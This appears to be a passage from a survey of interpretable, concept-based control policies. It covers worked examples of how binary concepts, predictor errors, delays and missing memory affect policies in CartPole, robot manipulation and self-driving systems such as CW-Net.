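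Combining the two designs shortens the formulas. A linear formula over pixels has thousands of coefficients for each action, while one over four concepts has four. If the action head is a ReLU network instead, the bottleneck still reduces the number of linear regions, because the number of inputs is the exponent in Hanin and Rolnick's estimate of the region count.

Many of the policies described so far use only one of the two designs. The action head that Raman and colleagues use for Pong is a network with roughly 80,000 weights, and Wabartha and Pineau's linear controllers were never exposed to a concept predictor's mistakes.

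### What the formula leaves unexplained

In CartPole, a linear action head with three concepts and two possible pushes has three weights and a constant for each push, or eight numbers in total. The concept predictor g that Raman and colleagues use is a standard image network whose usual form has about 1.7 million weights. A reader can work out by hand how "the pole leans right" led to a push, but not why g predicted that the pole leans right.

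*Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2026) presents CW-Net, which inserts a layer of concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" into a neural network that plans a car's path. *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026) recounts a test in which a real self-driving car kept stopping near a traffic cone. The operator blamed the cone, but the car still stopped after the researchers removed it. CW-Net's display showed that the planner was reacting to a stopped vehicle that did not exist.

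The display corrected the operator's explanation and helped the researchers fix the problem, but it did not show why the network detected a vehicle on an empty stretch of road. Tomov, who works for the car's developer, Motional, traces the error to the planner's training data, which the concept values do not describe.

### Yes/no concepts make the action constant

With k yes/no concepts, the action head can receive at most 2ᵏ different inputs, so it can produce at most 2ᵏ different outputs. A linear formula over such concepts is therefore a compact way to write a table that assigns one fixed action to each group of states with the same concept values.

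This is harmless when the agent picks from a short list of actions, as in a grid world, but it matters more when actions are continuous. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) describes the three concepts that Kenny and colleagues labelled for CarRacing, a simulated driving task with continuous steering, throttle and brake. The concepts are "straight", "left turn" and "right turn", and exactly one is true at a time. An action head that received only these labels could produce just three combinations of steering, throttle and brake, so it would have to take a gentle bend and a hairpin in the same way.

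More thresholds make the actions finer, but the number of concept combinations grows quickly. Three thresholds on each of HalfCheetah's 17 state variables would give 51 concepts and about 17 billion possible combinations of their values, and the action would still be constant within each combination. A linear controller that takes the state variables directly as input needs 17 coefficients and a constant for each joint.

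### A mass that has to stop at zero

Yes/no concepts can cause two problems, which a small example separates. A unit mass slides on a frictionless track, with position x and velocity v. The policy chooses the acceleration a. The mass starts at rest at x = 1 and has to come to rest at x = 0.

Suppose the only concept is whether x is positive. Let sign(x) be 1 if it is and −1 otherwise, and let the rule be

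a = −sign(x)

The mass accelerates to the left and reaches x = 0 at a speed of √2, or about 1.41. The push then reverses with the same strength, so it needs a full unit of distance to stop the mass. From x = −1 the same thing happens in the other direction, and the mass swings between 1 and −1 forever.

The rule fails because it has no information about velocity. At x = 0.5, a mass at rest needs a push to the left, while one already moving left at speed 1 needs to brake. Both states have the same concept value, so they get the same action. The environment's full state is x and v, but the concept list omits v, which makes the task partially observed. Measuring the position more precisely would not help, because even the rule a = −x, which uses the exact position, acts like a spring and also keeps the mass swinging between 1 and −1 forever.

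Now add a second concept, whether v is positive:

a = −sign(x) − 0.5 sign(v)

While the mass moves left towards 0, the two terms partly cancel and a is −0.5, so the mass reaches 0 at a speed of 1. Beyond 0, both terms push right and a is 1.5, which stops the mass after 1²/(2 × 1.5) = 1/3. Each swing is a third as long as the one before (1, 1/3, 1/9 and so on). Each also takes less time, so in theory the mass comes to rest after 6.3 seconds and infinitely many changes of direction.

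No motor can do that. The magnitude of the acceleration is never less than 0.5, even when the mass is very close to its target, so the policy cannot make a small correction and switches back and forth. This switching, which control engineers call chattering, wears out machinery.

The third rule uses the two numbers themselves:

a = −x − 2v

The position is then (1 + t)·e⁻ᵗ after t seconds. The mass never crosses 0, and it is about 0.04 away after five seconds and less than 0.001 away after ten. The second and third rules are equally short and easy to read, and both are linear in their concepts, so they differ only in which concepts they use.

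The raw scores that Raman and colleagues pass to the action head can soften such jumps, but they risk leakage. The HyperCombinator also jumps when it switches controllers, though Wabartha and Pineau did not find that this harmed stability in practice. Within each region, its action still varies with the state, so unlike a policy with a fixed action, it can push gently when needed.

### Small errors that add up

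A concept predictor takes time to run, and a velocity computed from successive images is always slightly out of date, so the concept values may reach the action head late, for example by 0.1 seconds.

| Rule | No delay | Delay of 0.1 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| −sign(x) | Swings between 1 and −1 forever | Swings grow to 1.29, then 1.62, and reach 5.7 by the tenth |
| −sign(x) − 0.5 sign(v) | Stops after 6.3 seconds | Keeps swinging about 0.07 to either side of 0 |
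| −x − 2v | Settles smoothly | Settles smoothly |

Under the first rule, the policy pushes the wrong way for a tenth of a second after each crossing. The mistake never gets longer, but its effects accumulate because each swing starts from the state the previous mistake produced.

The second rule jitters permanently, changing its action about three times a second. Reducing the delay to 0.01 seconds shrinks the swings to less than 0.001, but the policy then changes its action nearly 30 times a second. The third rule still settles with any delay up to about 0.65 seconds, because its action shrinks as the mass approaches the target.

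Driving researchers describe the same difficulty. A common test gives a planner recorded traffic and compares its planned path with the one a human driver took. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains why a planner can do well in this test and still crash. A small deviation puts the car in a state that the recordings do not contain, and the recorded traffic does not react to it. The survey also cautions that correct intermediate features do not guarantee a safe action. According to *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), written reasoning that improves a driving model's answers offline can still destabilise the car if it delays the action. A readable layer therefore needs testing at the speed the policy has to run.

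### How many concepts, and how accurate

Raman and colleagues measured how the number of concepts and their accuracy limit reward. Their 12 candidate concepts for CartPole are thresholds, with two each on the cart's position and the pole's angle and four each on the two velocities. A score of 100 means the pole stayed up for all 500 steps.

The score never rose above 38, or about 190 steps, with only two concepts, or above 43 with predictors that were 85% accurate. With three concepts and 95% accuracy, it reached 77, which is still only 385 steps. The policy therefore needs both enough concepts and accurate predictors.

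Even when each concept is predicted accurately, many steps can still contain a mistake. If errors were independent, three concepts at 95% accuracy would all be right on 86% of steps, which leaves about 71 steps with a mistake in a full episode. At 85% accuracy, about 193 steps would have one. Errors on neighbouring frames are probably correlated, since the images are so similar. This is worse for control because the policy can undo one wrong push, but several in a row in the same direction can bring the pole down.

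The concept accuracy needed differs in other environments. In MiniGrid, 95% accuracy was enough for a score of 93, but in Pong and the glucose task it was not enough for near-optimal reward. MiniGrid's learning curves show that more accurate concepts mainly speed up training, while more concepts raise the final score. Errors probably matter less in MiniGrid than in CartPole because a wrong turn in a grid world often adds only a few steps, whereas a wrong move in CartPole leaves the pole harder to save.

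### Corrections that lead to unfamiliar states

Because the action head learns to work with the predictor's errors, correcting those errors can make the policy worse. Suppose g always reports twice the sliding mass's true velocity, v. Training could then produce the rule a = −x − (reported velocity), which equals −x − 2v and makes the mass settle smoothly.

If a person replaces the reported velocity with the true one, the rule becomes a = −x − v. This brakes too weakly, and the mass overshoots to −0.16 before it comes back. In training the mass started at 1 and never crossed 0, so the correction takes it to positions that neither g nor f was trained on. A linear action head applies the same formula at these positions, which happens to work here. A neural network might output anything there, and g may also become less accurate, which would require more corrections.

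Partial corrections may have hurt the real tag-playing robots in this way. In CartPole, Raman and colleagues found that correcting half of the concepts raised the reward of the policy with DRS concepts by only 7%, compared with 30% for correcting three quarters. Anyone relying on corrections should therefore include corrected values in training and test long runs of corrections rather than single steps.

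### Memory

Velocity is one of many facts that a single image does not show. In *ECoMEM*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) call a task memory-dependent if two histories can end in the same observation, under the same instruction, but require different actions. Pressing a button three times is an example, because the button may look the same after the first press and the third.

*ConceptTree* shows how much a little memory can help a robot policy. Each of its concepts has to be visible in a single image, so no concept can describe motion or past events. The paper compares an action head that receives only the current concept values with one that also receives those from the previous step. It also compares a decision tree with a sparse linear formula on the same concepts. The table gives the average percentage of a task's steps that each policy chose correctly before its first mistake.

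| Task | Linear, current step | Linear, two steps | Tree, current step | Tree, two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store fruit and snacks | 85.7 | 100.0 | 95.6 | 94.9 |
| Heat bread | 29.7 | 79.7 | 35.7 | 84.6 |
| Prepare a cola | 69.8 | 87.3 | 78.4 | 95.1 |
| Brew coffee | 14.6 | 18.2 | 22.6 | 37.1 |

Heating bread uses some skills more than once, so the policy needs to distinguish the stages of the task. On this task, one step of memory added about 50 points with either action head, while replacing the linear formula with a tree added only 5 or 6. When a simple action head fails, designers should therefore check what its inputs leave out before making the head more complicated.

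The tree was also easier to follow for a single decision. It tested three to six concepts on average, while the linear formula used 16 to 19 coefficients for each skill. But a tree switches abruptly at its thresholds. In one case, the value for "bread inside microwave" was 0.555 and the threshold was 0.578, so the policy chose to open the microwave when it should have closed it. Setting the value to 1 corrected the choice. As a probability, 0.555 means the bread is more likely inside than not, so a concept value that gives the correct yes/no answer could still lead to the wrong branch.

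Counting requires remembering more than one step. Liu and colleagues keep a list of records, such as "object 2 is inside container 1" or the number of completed pick-and-place cycles. Fixed rules update the list from object detectors and the gripper's state. For example, the rules don't delete an object after a missed detection, and they count each event only once. A small network then passes the records to a large vision-language-action model, which turns images and an instruction into robot movements.

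Across 16 simulated tasks, this system succeeded 82.4% of the time. The best alternative with another kind of memory succeeded 44.5% of the time, the same base model without memory 17.9%, and people 90.5%. In a separate test, a real robot arm had to move a cup back and forth, or scoop and pour beans, a requested number of times. It succeeded in 68 of 79 trials with the records and 5 of 58 without them. Four of those five successes were in trials that required a single scoop.

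The records are readable, but they are not a bottleneck, because the model also receives the camera images. Even so, the model did not reliably use the images to detect wrong records. When Liu and colleagues made the detectors search for "an object" instead of the one named in the instruction, success fell from 86% to 24% in one task and from 72% to 2% in another. Adding accurate but irrelevant types of record also cut success, from 84% to 42% and from 64% to 8%. A longer list of concepts can therefore make a policy perform worse, as well as make it harder to read.

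### How small the tested systems are

Most systems in this field are very small. CartPole has four state variables, the grid worlds have a few dozen cells, and the Go experiments used a 7 × 7 board. Kenny and colleagues observe that most research on interpreting self-driving systems is also limited to simulations or toy setups, because real-world deployment is difficult.

The robot experiments are more realistic, but their readable parts are still small. In *ConceptTree*, a real Franka arm carried out four tasks with between 11 and 21 concepts each. The tree chooses among skills such as "open" and "pour", and a separate neural controller performs each one. The paper reports that these controllers can succeed more than 90% of the time. At 90%, a chain of ten skills would succeed only 35% of the time, and the tree could not explain why the other attempts failed. The scores in the table measure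 the choice of skill, not whether the arm completed the task.

CW-Net is the largest test of a concept layer inside a working control system. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the researchers trained it on 130 million examples of driving scenes and tested it with a safety driver on a private track. Tomov says they also collected data on public roads around Las Vegas, and that the concept layer changed driving performance by less than 1% in benchmarks. The planner was an earlier experimental version with known gaps, so the results do not show how the method would work on the company's current system.

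One of those tests also shows how much of a machine's behaviour can come from outside its policy. The car reliably stopped for a cyclist, and the safety driver assumed that the planner had responded to the cyclist. CW-Net's concepts indicated that it had not. An emergency braking system had stopped the car, and the planner's own path would have led to a collision. The driver could not have learned this by watching the car, because its behaviour looked correct. After reading the display, the driver became more careful around cyclists.

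In other large models, researchers usually look for concepts after training. *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) identifies internal activity that corresponds to ideas such as "slow", and alters that activity to change a robot's behaviour. *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) applies a similar approach to driving models. It finds that spurious correlations often affect their predictions, and that adjusting a model's concepts while it runs makes the planned paths safer. These methods work on existing models, but unnamed activity can still influence the action, as it can through a residual channel.

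Work on language models is at an even earlier stage. *From Found to Designed* (2026) notes that researchers have only recently begun to treat concepts as an explicit part of a model's core structure. Tec and colleagues' heat-warning agents come close to the combined design, but no linear formula connects the agents' rules to their actions.
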